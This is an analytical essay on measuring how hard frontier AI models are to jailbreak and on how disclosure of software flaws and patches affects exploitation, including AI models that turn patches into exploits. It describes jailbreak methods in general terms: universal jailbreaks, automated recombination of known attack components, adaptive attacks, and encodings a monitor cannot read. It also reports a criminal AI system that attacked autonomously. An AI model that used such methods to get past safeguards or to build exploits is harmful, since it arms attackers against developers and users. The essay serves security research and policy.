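UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares how much expert time it took to get two leading models, released six months apart, to answer requests about biological misuse. The first took about 10 minutes because a publicly known jailbreak worked on it. The second took more than seven hours, about forty times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak. AISI still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and these jailbreaks got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

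Xander Davies, whose team at AISI does this testing, reported in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the times varied just as widely between subjects and between developers.

| What differs | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Release date (biological misuse) | about 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Kind of request, on the same model | about 10 minutes for other harms | about 5 hours for biological misuse |
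| Developer, among recent models | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

The fortyfold rise applies to one of the most heavily defended subjects on a well-defended model. The same developer's safeguards may fail within minutes on another subject, and AISI found that models answered some prohibited requests without a jailbreak. Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, have improved much less. Users can cheaply remove these models' refusal training or switch off their classifiers, and the developer cannot fix a jailbreak in copies that other people control.

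Two measurements are also weak evidence of a trend, because finding a jailbreak involves luck and AISI chose this pair to illustrate progress. But luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If the two models had been equally hard to break, with the same chance of success in every hour, there would have been only about a 1 in 43 chance of the second search taking at least 42 times as long as the first.

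A bigger problem is that the experts used an existing public jailbreak on the first model but had to invent one for the second. Presumably the public jailbreaks they knew no longer worked, or they wouldn't have spent seven hours on the task. If the first developer had fixed only that one public jailbreak, the experts might have found another that worked in another 10 minutes, or they might have needed hours to invent one. We can't tell which from this comparison, so fixes for known jailbreaks could account for almost none of the fortyfold rise or for most of it.

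The testers have changed as well. Davies said that whenever defenders made progress, the AISI team developed more sophisticated attacks. If the 2025 experts were better than the 2024 experts, seven hours understates how much harder the second model was to break. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation could reduce the expert hours needed in future even if no safeguard got worse.

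AISI's later results are for cybersecurity. Its experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, and often only hours to develop each new one against GPT-5.6 that summer. These times aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the tests differed in how much the testers could see, and Davies gave 10 minutes for harms other than biological misuse without naming them. Still, six hours is much longer than 10 minutes, which may mean that developers have since extended their strongest protection to cybersecurity.

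Seven hours is one working day for one expert. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer, and a novice may be unable to tell whether the model's answers are accurate. The rise therefore matters most for people with little skill or patience, but a well-funded group could pay an expert for many such days.

### Capability and investment

AISI has found little sign that smarter models resist jailbreaks better. Davies said that people had expected them to, because they would understand what a user is up to. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public contest it ran with the security company Gray Swan AI. More capable models resisted attacks slightly better, but capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

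UK AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building, testing and deploying defenses. The contest alone can't establish this, because a weak correlation between capability and robustness leaves many other explanations open. The difference between subjects is better evidence. General capability can't explain why one model takes five hours to break in biology and 10 minutes elsewhere, and developers are known to have aimed additional classifiers and training at biology. Some of that gap may still come from the subject itself because, as AISI points out, misuse that resembles few harmless requests is easier to block without annoying legitimate users.

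Greater capability can even make a model easier to attack if its defenses don't keep up. AISI gives the example of an attacker who talks to the model in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model cannot understand. Wei and colleagues warned about this mismatch in 2023.

### The price of recombining known jailbreaks

A second study, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates in dollars what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on over 75% of a domain's harmful requests. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into basic building blocks and wrote software that automatically recombined them into a vast range of attacks. FAR.AI then ran several hundred thousand prompts against the models under identical conditions, in several domains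 including chemical, biological and cyber threats. The estimates assume the attacker has the same software.

Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to break. An attack that worked in every domain cost $58 to develop, and one that worked only in cybersecurity cost $24. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for these two models and no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that finding one for either of them this way, if one exists, would probably cost more than $14,000.

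The result for the two stronger models is good evidence that defenses can cover recombinations. Simple techniques can be combined in too many ways for a developer to block each combination separately, so Anthropic and OpenAI must have defenses that work on combinations they never listed. These defenses could detect the building blocks inside an unfamiliar attack, as Pu and colleagues trained small models to do, or they could check the request or the answer for harm, however it is disguised. FAR.AI's test doesn't show which explanation is right.

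FAR.AI's test reveals little about new techniques, because its software can only rearrange the building blocks FAR.AI put into it. Some of these came from public forums and code repositories, where FAR.AI says anyone could find them in about fifteen minutes, so developers could have prepared for them. This limitation mattered with GPT-5.6. AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, whereas FAR.AI's software found none in Sol. The experts could see the safeguards' internal verdicts, which helped them a great deal, but they could also invent attacks and learn from failures.

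FAR.AI acknowledges that it did not test every existing attack and that it deliberately held some back. Its headline costs assume an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models an expert attacker found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Because a universal jailbreak must work on three-quarters of the requests in a domain, a technique that worked on 70% would not count, though it would be a serious problem for the developer.

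A smaller study of the same generation of models, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), found a similar division between old and adaptive attacks. It covered hundreds of thousands of automated jailbreak attempts on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests and four families of attack. Three AI judges voted on every apparent success. Attacks that disguise a request in a fixed way had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that kept revising the prompt in response to the model.

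The leaderboard also shows a form of displacement that tests of a single model miss. FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others. If any of the four models could supply what the attacker wants, the attack costs $58, however much Anthropic and OpenAI spend on safeguards. Their spending protects against harms that only the strongest models can help with. According to UK AISI, even that protection is temporary, because the cost of building a model with a given capability falls quickly and not everyone who builds one will protect it well. Strong safeguards on the best models give defenders time to prepare.

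The leaderboard's first edition compares developers at one moment, so it cannot show that the price of breaking any model has risen. FAR.AI plans to add new models as they appear. It will also need to add new attacks, because a fixed set of building blocks would gradually become a test of old jailbreaks.

### Old and new attacks on GPT-6 Astra

Developers also test each new model against the jailbreaks that worked on earlier ones. Programmers call this regression testing, because it checks whether an old fault has returned. AI developers need it because a fix does not automatically carry over to a new model. For example, OpenAI has to train separate classifiers on each model's activations, because activation patterns differ between models.

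OpenAI reran its historical jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with all the safeguards in place and found "no material regressions". The old cybersecurity jailbreaks and their variations produced no working exploits, but the search for new techniques found jailbreaks.

The regression tests show that OpenAI's fixes still worked after the change of model, which matters because attackers can easily try old jailbreaks. They don't show how hard Astra is to break in other ways. OpenAI doesn't say how many old jailbreaks it tested or how similar they are, and a company that retests jailbreaks it has already fixed should expect to pass.

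Comparisons between an old model and a new one can also mislead when the attacks were made for the old one. Suppose two models each fail on their own random tenth of all possible attack prompts. If a tester collects only prompts that beat the older model, the older model will refuse none of them and the newer one will refuse about 90%. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this effect in its fixed set of jailbreak prompts. It says the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are expected because the prompts were designed to break earlier models. Keeping some attackers out of the training data, as OpenAI did, doesn't remove this bias.

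OpenAI's test with adaptive attackers is fairer because they can look for each model's own weaknesses, changing their strategy during a conversation in response to the model's answers. OpenAI had kept these attackers out of Astra's training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained on. Astra still did better than its predecessors. The test ran without classifiers, so the improvement must come from the model itself.

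Four private organizations then attacked the model with its safeguards in place. They had experience with earlier OpenAI models and could see which layer had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. To meet them, an attack must unlock prohibited behavior, and OpenAI also considers how much the attack degrades the model's performance. Before launching GPT-5.6, by contrast, OpenAI had to mitigate problems that outside organizations reported. This suggests that Astra takes more effort to break than GPT-5.6, but OpenAI doesn't report how many hours the testers spent. Its account of jailbreak testing on Astra also includes no round by AISI, which had found universal jailbreaks in both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

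OpenAI's computing figures can't be used to compare how hard its models are to break. The company reports about 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of its automated testing of Astra, compared with more than 700,000 for its search on GPT-5.6. The Astra figure leaves out the computing used by the attacking models, and OpenAI says its attackers have become more efficient, so the lower number doesn't mean that Astra was easier to break or that OpenAI tried less hard. A useful series would report how much computing it took to find the first universal jailbreak of each model, using the same attacker every time.

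### Anthropic's pause on releases

Anthropic has comparatively strong safeguards, but it decided they were not strong enough for its new frontier models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of these models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The pause delayed some launches. Amodei wrote that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

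News reports partly confused this release pause with another decision in the same essay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model until at least January, and that no security incident prompted the delay. The training delay concerns safety and security more generally, and only the release pause is tied to the classifiers that screen for misuse.

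The pause is informative because it cost Anthropic money, whereas announcing a successful fix costs a company nothing, though Anthropic also benefits from a reputation for caution. Four months earlier, Fable 5 had been one of the two models that FAR.AI could not break. That result is consistent with the pause because FAR.AI measured how much it would cost to break a model, while Anthropic was judging whether its classifiers were good enough for more capable models. A safeguard can become inadequate without getting weaker if a new model can do more damage, because more attackers will find it worthwhile to spend $14,000 or a week of expert time on a jailbreak.

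The pause suggests that Anthropic didn't think its existing classifiers, with all the fixes it had made, would be enough for the next models. But it isn't evidence that earlier fixes failed to generalize, because Amodei doesn't say which tests the classifiers failed, or whether the problem was jailbreaks, ordinary harmful requests that the classifiers missed, or too many false positives.

### Individual fixes and new layers

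Together, these measurements make it likely that the best-defended models have become harder to break, at least in the subjects their developers care about most. They don't show how much of the improvement came from fixing individual jailbreaks, because developers released those fixes together with new layers of defense and new models. UK AISI credits new safety training, additional monitoring, and more effort to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly. OpenAI says that for GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that read the model's activations and improved its coverage of jailbreaks found by automated testing. For Astra, it changed the model's training and gave its monitoring of high-risk users more context.

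One small clue comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, where existing safeguards provided most of the protection against the strongest jailbreak and a later fix provided the rest. But OpenAI may have trained some of those safeguards on earlier jailbreaks.

That possibility makes the two causes hard to separate even in principle. Developers train classifiers on the jailbreaks people report, so a new layer may reflect what they learned from many old fixes. A report can also lead to a new design, as when Anthropic restructured its safeguards after testers hid harmful exchanges in an encoding. It would be arbitrary to count that redesign as a fix or as a new layer.

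A developer could still measure part of the difference by testing one model with four versions of its safeguards: the old layers with and without the latest fixes, and the new layers with and without them. Equally skilled testers would attack each version for the same number of hours, with different people on each so that nobody could reuse what they had learned. If the fixes only slowed down the jailbreaks that prompted them, testers using new attacks would break the fixed and unfixed versions about equally fast. No developer seems to have published such a comparison, although any developer could switch the components on and off.

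## How soon attacks follow the disclosure of a software flaw

Nobody seems to keep public records of when attackers first use each jailbreak, so it is hard to study whether publishing one helps attackers. Security companies have kept such records for software flaws for years. Their usual measure is the time-to-exploit, which is the time from a flaw's disclosure or patch to the first known attack, and is negative if the attack came first.

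Companies calculate the time from disclosure to attack so differently that their figures for 2025 range from −7 to 120 days. The lowest is an estimate by Google's security company Mandiant in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). Black Hat MEA's *From 745 days to 44* reports the company Flashpoint's figure of 44 days. The highest is from the company VulnCheck's report *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026).

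| Company | Counts from | Kind of average | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | the patch | mean | −7 days (estimated) |
| Flashpoint | disclosure | "average", presumably a mean | 44 days |
| VulnCheck | the flaw's entry in the CVE list | median | 120 days |

The CVE list is the public catalog that gives each known flaw a number.

### Starting points, averages and samples

Suppose a researcher publicly describes a flaw on March 1. Its CVE entry appears on March 4, attackers first use the flaw on March 6, and the vendor releases a patch on March 10. The time-to-exploit is then 5 days if measured from disclosure, 2 days if measured from the CVE entry, and −4 days if measured from the patch.

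Counting from disclosure instead of from the patch can change the sign of an average. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) studied 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019 for Mandiant. Vendors released a patch on the day of disclosure in 59% of cases, but the average gap between disclosure and patch was about nine days. Counting from disclosure would add those nine days to the average for a set of flaws like this. If the gap was the same in 2025, Mandiant's average of −7 days would become about +2.

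The choice between median and mean matters even more, because some flaws go unused for years. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows how widely times vary around the median of 120 days. Of the 884 flaws that VulnCheck first saw exploited in 2025, attackers had used 256 by the day the CVE entry appeared, but 111 only after more than four years. Even if we count every early attack as day zero, the mean must be above 320 days. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* reports a median of 5 days and a mean of 28.5 for the same set of serious flaws. Rapid7 counts the days until a US government agency adds the flaw to its list of exploited flaws, which may be some time after the first attack.

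The choice of flaws also affects the median. Rapid7 (2023) reported a median of one day for 2022, but it studied 50 of that year's most notable flaws and attacks, and flaws often become notable because attackers used them quickly. VulnCheck's 884 flaws include many that are old or in obscure website plugins, so its median is bound to be longer.

All these figures depend on the first *known* attack. Metrick and colleagues point out that victims often don't disclose when an attack happened, and that some attacks go unnoticed. The first attack may therefore have happened earlier than recorded, which would make the true time-to-exploit shorter.

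### Mandiant's falling average

Mandiant's series of averages goes back to 2018. SoS-VO's news summary *Time-To-Exploit* gives the averages up to early 2021. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives those for 2021 to 2023, and the same site's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the last two.

| Period | Mean time from patch to first known attack |
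|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimated) |

A negative average is easy to misread. Here are two invented sets of five flaws, both with a mean of −7 days.

| Set | Days from patch to first attack | Mean | Median | Attacked before the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −30, −20, −10, +5, +20 | −7 | −10 | 3 of 5 |
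| B | −60, +2, +5, +8, +10 | −7 | +5 | 1 of 5 |

Attackers usually exploited flaws before the patch in set A and after it in set B, where one long-running secret attack pulled the mean below zero. We can't tell from the mean alone which set Mandiant's flaws resemble.

Other evidence suggests that they are more like set A. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum, reports that attackers exploited 97 of the 138 flaws in Mandiant's 2023 sample (70%) before a patch existed. The share was 58% in the 2018–2019 sample and, according to CPO Magazine, 61% to 62% in the years between.

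So most flaws in the early sample were zero-days too, although the average for that period was 63 days. A few flaws that attackers first exploited very late could explain the high average. Metrick and colleagues mention two flaws, numbered in 2010 and 2012, that attackers were first seen exploiting in 2019. The early sample could include such flaws because it covered anything exploited during the period. The 2023 sample contained only flaws disclosed that year, which rules out such long delays. Mandiant may have left extreme cases out of its 63-day average, but if it didn't, part of the fall to 5 days comes from the change of sample rather than from faster attackers.

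Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), of Google's threat intelligence group, counted 100 zero-days in use in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, which is within the range of the previous few years. The fall in the average time from patch to exploitation since 2023, from 5 days to −7, therefore doesn't mean that attackers are using more and more zero-days. They may have been using zero-days for longer before the patch, or exploiting patched flaws sooner, and the average doesn't separate the two.

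Secondhand accounts of these figures are often wrong. CISO Community's *The striking collapse of the handoff window* (2026) calls the −7 days a median, which would be a different finding, as sets A and B show. CybelAngel's *Time to Exploit Has Collapsed to 5 Days* gives 5 days for 2024, when Mandiant's average was −1. AlgeriaTech says the same Mandiant report found that attackers exploit 28.3% of CVEs within 24 hours of disclosure. Kutscher's summary of that report doesn't include this figure, and it can't be right as stated, because attackers are known to exploit only one or two flaws in a hundred. The figure is much closer to the share of *exploited* flaws that attackers use early.

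### The share attacked by the day of publication

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that attackers had used 29% of 884 flaws on or before the day the CVE entry appeared, up from 23.6% in 2024. Measuring this share directly avoids some of the problems with averages.

Some of these were not zero-days. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, Garrity said that some vendors described a flaw in a public advisory before attackers exploited it, and the CVE entry came last. Those attackers may well have learned of the flaw from the advisory. Attackers therefore exploited at most 29% of the flaws in this sample before any public notice, counting only attacks that were detected.

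The increase didn't last. In the first half of 2026 the share fell back to 23.4%, while the median time to exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. One measure suggests that attackers became slower and the other that they became faster. The full spread explains this:

| First known attack, counted from the CVE entry | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the same day | 29% | 23% |
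| 1 to 31 days after | 9% | 15% |
| 32 days to a year after | 26% | 32% |
| 1 to 2 years after | 10% | 11% |
| 2 to 4 years after | 13% | 7% |
| More than 4 years after | 13% | 11% |

Attackers started exploiting fewer flaws before publication, more in the month after it, and fewer that were two to four years old. The second row is the most relevant to whether publication helps attackers, because in these cases somebody could have read about a flaw and then used it. But it doesn't show that they did, because an attacker might have found the same flaw independently.

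### Flaws that nobody attacks

Time-to-exploit covers only flaws that attackers have used. VulnCheck (2026) found that attackers had exploited about 1% of the flaws numbered in 2025 by the end of that year. When a new flaw is announced, attackers therefore most likely haven't used it and never will, even though the average time-to-exploit is −7 days.

This selection can also make the average fall when attackers do less. In set A, the slowest first attack came 20 days after the patch. If that flaw had never been exploited, the mean would drop from −7 days to about −14. Attackers would seem twice as fast, although the only change would be that they exploited four flaws instead of five.

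The number of published flaws has meanwhile roughly doubled. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that VulnCheck's count for 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13. Another count stood at 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

A steady share is only partly reassuring, because the number of exploited flaws still doubles if the total number of flaws doubles. The share is also a rough measure. It is the number of flaws that attackers were first seen using in a period, including old ones, divided by the number published in that period. Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks both numbers, deliberately does not divide one by the other, partly because more organizations can now issue CVE numbers, which increases the number of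 published flaws without any change in what attackers do.

A crude test of whether publication by itself attracts attacks is whether a surge in published flaws brings a similar surge in early attacks. Garrity found that 45% more flaws were published in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but about 200 were exploited within 31 days, in line with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. Attackers were no more drawn to flaws credited to AI-assisted searches than to others, with 14 out of 1,061 (1.3%) known to have been exploited.

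So far, publishing many more flaws has not brought a proportionate rise in early attacks. Attackers may only be able to take up so many new flaws at a time, or most of the additional ones may not be worth using. Evidence of attacks often surfaces late, so the figure of 200 may still rise.

### Does disclosure cause attacks?

Measuring how a flaw's publication affects attacks requires knowing how often attackers used the flaw before and after. In *Before We Knew It*, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras (2012) looked for attacks that came before publication, using records of the files that 11 million computers had downloaded over about four years. Once a flaw was public and security companies had identified malicious files that exploited it, Bilge and Dumitras searched the old records for the same files.

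One study found 18 zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploited before disclosure. Eleven of them had not previously been identified as zero-days. The attacks before disclosure lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

That range is very wide, and even its upper end doesn't prove that disclosure caused the increase. The rise in attacks may instead have led to the disclosure, as Rescorla would expect. A patch often comes out at the same time and can itself reveal the flaw to attackers. The sample also leaves out attacks that nobody detected. Still, the results fit Rescorla's assumption that most exploitation happens in the public phase. They give weaker support to his assumption that most of the *damage* happens then, since someone with a zero-day may save it for a few valuable targets.

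In some cases, more groups begin exploiting a flaw after it is disclosed or patched. Metrick and colleagues describe a flaw in Adobe Flash that a North Korean espionage group was exploiting by September 2017. Within eight days of its disclosure, a Russian group was using it too, and criminals followed within about a month. According to Help Net Security's article on the *M-Trends* report, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft SharePoint before the patches came out in late July 2025, and three more did so afterward.

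Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang (2006) tried to separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of the patch. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, they used decoy computers, placed on the internet to record attacks, to compare flaws that were still secret, public but unpatched, or public and patched.

On average, the patched flaws drew the most attacks. But after accounting for how long each flaw had been public, Arora and colleagues found that a patch's effect depended on whether the flaw was already public when the vendor patched it. If it was, attacks decreased at first and then slowly rose again. If the patch was also the first public notice of the flaw, attacks spiked and then gradually declined. This pattern is what one would expect if the news attracts attackers and the patch, once people install it, makes the flaw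 less useful to them.

Decoy machines, however, mostly record attackers who try every machine they can find. A careful spy who picks a few targets will rarely touch one, so the study may understate attacks on secret flaws. People also didn't choose at random which flaws to disclose, so the disclosed flaws may have been more attractive to attackers to begin with.

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham compared attacks on flaws that researchers had announced to everyone at once (full disclosure) with attacks on flaws reported through channels that limit what the public learns at first. They tracked the attacks using alerts from systems that monitor company networks for intrusions.

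Full disclosure made a first attack more likely, spread attacks faster and brought them to more of the possible targets. It did not change the total number of attacks, but they came earlier, when more machines were unpatched. The effect was stronger when people reported many flaws at once, perhaps because defenders were too busy to deal with them all. If that still holds, full disclosure was a riskier choice in 2026 than in a year with fewer reported flaws.

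The main problem with this comparison is that researchers choose how to disclose a flaw. Someone might publish a flaw at once because the vendor ignored a private report, and a vendor that ignores reports may also be slow to patch. Mitra and Ransbotham could adjust for the differences they measured, but not for all the others.

*OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes the attacks that followed VulnCheck's publication of a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a free program for medical records, on November 8, 2026. VulnCheck set up vulnerable decoys in seven countries, and the first attacks arrived the next day. By November 27 the decoys had recorded 1,053 attacks, more than half of which used a single flaw.

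Publication probably prompted many of these attacks, given their timing. But VulnCheck put the decoys online only after it had published the flaws, so there is no earlier period to compare. Two of the eight flaws that attackers used were from earlier in the year, and some attackers may already have been interested in the program. Attackers were also selective, as in the broader figures. More than 100 OpenEMR flaws became public that month, and attackers used only six of them against the decoys.

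### Published instructions and the effort of using them

Disclosure can mean anything from a short warning to a working exploit, the code that carries out an attack. Publishing an exploit sometimes brings attacks much sooner than a warning would. Metrick and colleagues list nine flaws that attackers probably exploited within two days of an exploit's release.

But a list of fast cases is also a selected sample. For flaws disclosed in 2023, Mandiant found no consistent relation between the release of an exploit and the timing of attacks. Of the flaws with a public exploit or demonstration, 72% were not known to have been exploited. Help Net Security's account of that analysis compares two flaws. One, in a WordPress payment plugin, was simple to exploit, and attacks began soon after exploit code came out. The other, in Fortinet's network equipment, also got immediate attention and public exploits,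 but attacks took much longer to appear because several layers of protection made the flaw hard to exploit reliably.

A published jailbreak is probably more like the WordPress flaw, because copying a working prompt takes little skill, at least until the developer responds. An attacker has more work to do if only the general idea is published. A jailbreak against a system with account bans and several classifiers may be closer to the Fortinet case, since a prompt that worked once for a researcher may not work reliably for others.

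### First attacks and later ones

Attackers can exploit many flaws before disclosure and still launch many attacks afterward, because time-to-exploit records only the first attack on each flaw. VulnCheck's 29% is therefore a share of flaws, not attacks. If attackers use a flaw 10 times before disclosure and 10,000 times afterward, it counts as exploited early, although 99.9% of the attacks came later.

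There is fairly strong evidence that publishing a flaw can draw attacks to it. Each of the three studies has serious confounds, but they used different data and methods, and the individual cases are consistent with their findings. The size of the effect is uncertain, and for most flaws there seems to be no effect.

Many attackers also don't wait for publication. In Mandiant's samples, the share of flaws exploited before a patch was available rose from 58% in 2018 to 70% in 2023. It is less clear whether the share is still growing, because VulnCheck's share in early 2026 was back at its 2024 level and Google's count of zero-days has been stable.

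For jailbreaks, this suggests that keeping a technique confidential mostly hinders people who would have copied it, and they may be the large majority of attackers. Only a fix can stop an attacker who has already found the technique.

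## Learning about a flaw from its patch

Attackers may be able to work out a flaw from its patch, even if the vendor publishes no description, because the patch changes the code that was wrong. Many flaws are missing checks. The program accepts an input it should reject, such as a number too large for the memory reserved for it, and the patch adds the check. By comparing the two versions, attackers can see where the program went wrong and roughly what kind of input it mishandled. They can then use that knowledge against any machine that still runs the old version.

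Security specialists were already comparing patched and unpatched programs by hand when Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008) automated the work in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*. They gave their software five Microsoft programs, each before and after a patch, and it produced an exploit for all five. This usually took a few minutes, and the fastest took less than 30 seconds. For some of the flaws, the researchers knew of no earlier public exploit.

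Brumley and colleagues counted any input that made the unpatched program behave unsafely as an exploit, and at first some of these inputs only crashed it. None of their three kinds of analysis worked on all five programs, and the method covered only patches that add a check. They still argued that defenders should assume attackers can use a patch to create an exploit, and that anyone who has received a patch "should be considered armed with an exploit".

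Brumley and colleagues worried mainly about how vendors distributed patches. It took about a day for 80% of the computers that check Windows Update for a new patch to do so, and an attacker who got the patch early could attack machines that had not yet had a chance to download it. The researchers discussed three remedies. A vendor could hide the important change among many irrelevant ones, but it is hard to know how many are enough, and they may slow the program down. It could instead send everyone an encrypted patch and release the short key later, so that all users could install the patch at the same moment. This delays the fix for everyone, which is a problem if a few attackers are already using the flaw. Finally, users' computers could pass the patch to each other to speed up delivery, though perhaps not by enough. The last two remedies also do little for computers that are offline at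 the time.

All three deal with the time before people can install a patch, but many organizations take much longer than that to install it. Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* that the credit-rating company Moody's found a median patching time of 87 days for flaws already known to be under attack.

### Anthropic's experiment

Slow patching was less dangerous when few people could turn a patch into an exploit. In one Mandiant sample from 2020, 16 of 25 patched flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this exploit development Anthropic's models could do on their own.

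They began with 18 security fixes to the JavaScript engine of the Firefox browser, the part that runs programs embedded in web pages. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so outsiders can read a fix before the release that contains it. Each model received the changed code, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and the engine before and after the fix. The models had no internet access and no description of the flaw.

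The researchers graded two steps. To reproduce a flaw, a model had to write an input that crashed the old engine but not the fixed one. To exploit it, the model had to read a random secret from a file that the engine should not be able to reach, using an attack that worked only on the old version.

Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, reproduced 14 of the 18 flaws, 13 of them within 40 minutes. It built eight working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. The median time between the publication of a fix and its release to users was 19 days.

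The second test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft keeps the source code private, so the models worked from the compiled program, which people can't easily read, using standard analysis tools and Microsoft's short public notice about each flaw. Mythos Preview reproduced 18 of the flaws within six hours, for about $2,200 in total. It then built eight full exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. A full exploit had to give an ordinary user complete control of the computer. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview reproduced 13 of those.

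Weaker models were much closer to Mythos Preview at reproducing flaws than at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.8 reproduced 11 of the Firefox flaws and 15 of the Windows flaws, but built only two exploits for Firefox and none for Windows. It was also less reliable than Mythos Preview, which succeeded in all 50 attempts on seven Firefox flaws, while Opus 4.8 did so on one. The older Opus 4.5 reproduced only two Firefox flaws in the main test. Locating a flaw from its patch therefore seems to be easier than exploiting it, and several publicly available models were already fairly good at it.

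These results cover only part of a real attack. Xiao and colleagues tested the Firefox engine outside the browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Firefox handles web pages inside a sandbox, a restricted process, so an attacker needs one flaw to take over that process and another to escape from it. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run a program on the computer. The experiment also left out finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection.

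A more important limit here is that the researchers did not have the models look for the same flaws without the patches. Mythos Preview can also find unknown flaws, so some of its success might not have depended on the patch. The experiment shows how quickly a model can go from a patch to an exploit, but not how much faster the patch made it.

Anthropic also ran its public models with their safeguards turned off. Ordinary users would have to jailbreak those models first or use a model without effective safeguards.

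### Whole browsers and compiled updates

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, a study for the research organization Epoch AI, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested one such model against complete versions of Firefox. The model was GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. For each of six releases from September and October 2026, it had only the information public when the release came out. It built a web page that read a file from the visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. The attack worked on all six releases and cost about $1,000 in computing each time. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

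This removes the largest limit of Anthropic's Firefox test, but the patches weren't enough for attacks on the most recent releases, which also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in late October, so a later attacker would need another such flaw. The $1,000 figure also leaves out preparation, and the whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000. The researchers spent a similar amount on Google's Chrome browser without success.

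David and Gervais (2026), in *Patch2Vuln*, had narrower success with compiled updates. They gave an AI agent 20 security updates for Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, and five controls with no known security fix. The agent, which used GPT-5.5, saw only the compiled programs and had no public notice of the flaws. It located the repaired code in 10 of the 20 updates and identified an acceptable cause of the flaw in 11. It correctly found no vulnerability in any of the controls, although three contained real changes.

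In seven of the ten updates where the agent missed the repaired code, it was never given the relevant part of the program. Usually the comparison software had failed to pick that part out from the changes, which in some updates covered hundreds of functions. Better comparison software might therefore help as much as a better model. The agent produced no crashes or exploits, but David and Gervais had told it not to write working attacks and allowed only a limited set of safe tests, so this result is weak evidence of what it could have done.

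The agent's difficulties do suggest that a vendor can make a flaw harder to find by including the fix in a large update and publishing no description. Some vendors release fixes silently, according to *From LLMs to Agents* (2025), but this also makes it harder for users to recognize urgent updates. *PoCEvolve* (2026) found that the fix is often the only public information about a flaw.

A description alone can also reveal a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer who knew only roughly what an unpublished flaw was about, but whose AI agents used that to find it before the patch came out.

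### Attackers who use patches

Criminals have begun to automate patch comparison. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google found an AI system that continuously compares widely used software before and after each patch, writes an exploit and runs it without human help. The server that hosted the system also held data stolen from victims. Matthews (2026) reports in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many organizations the attackers had broken into.

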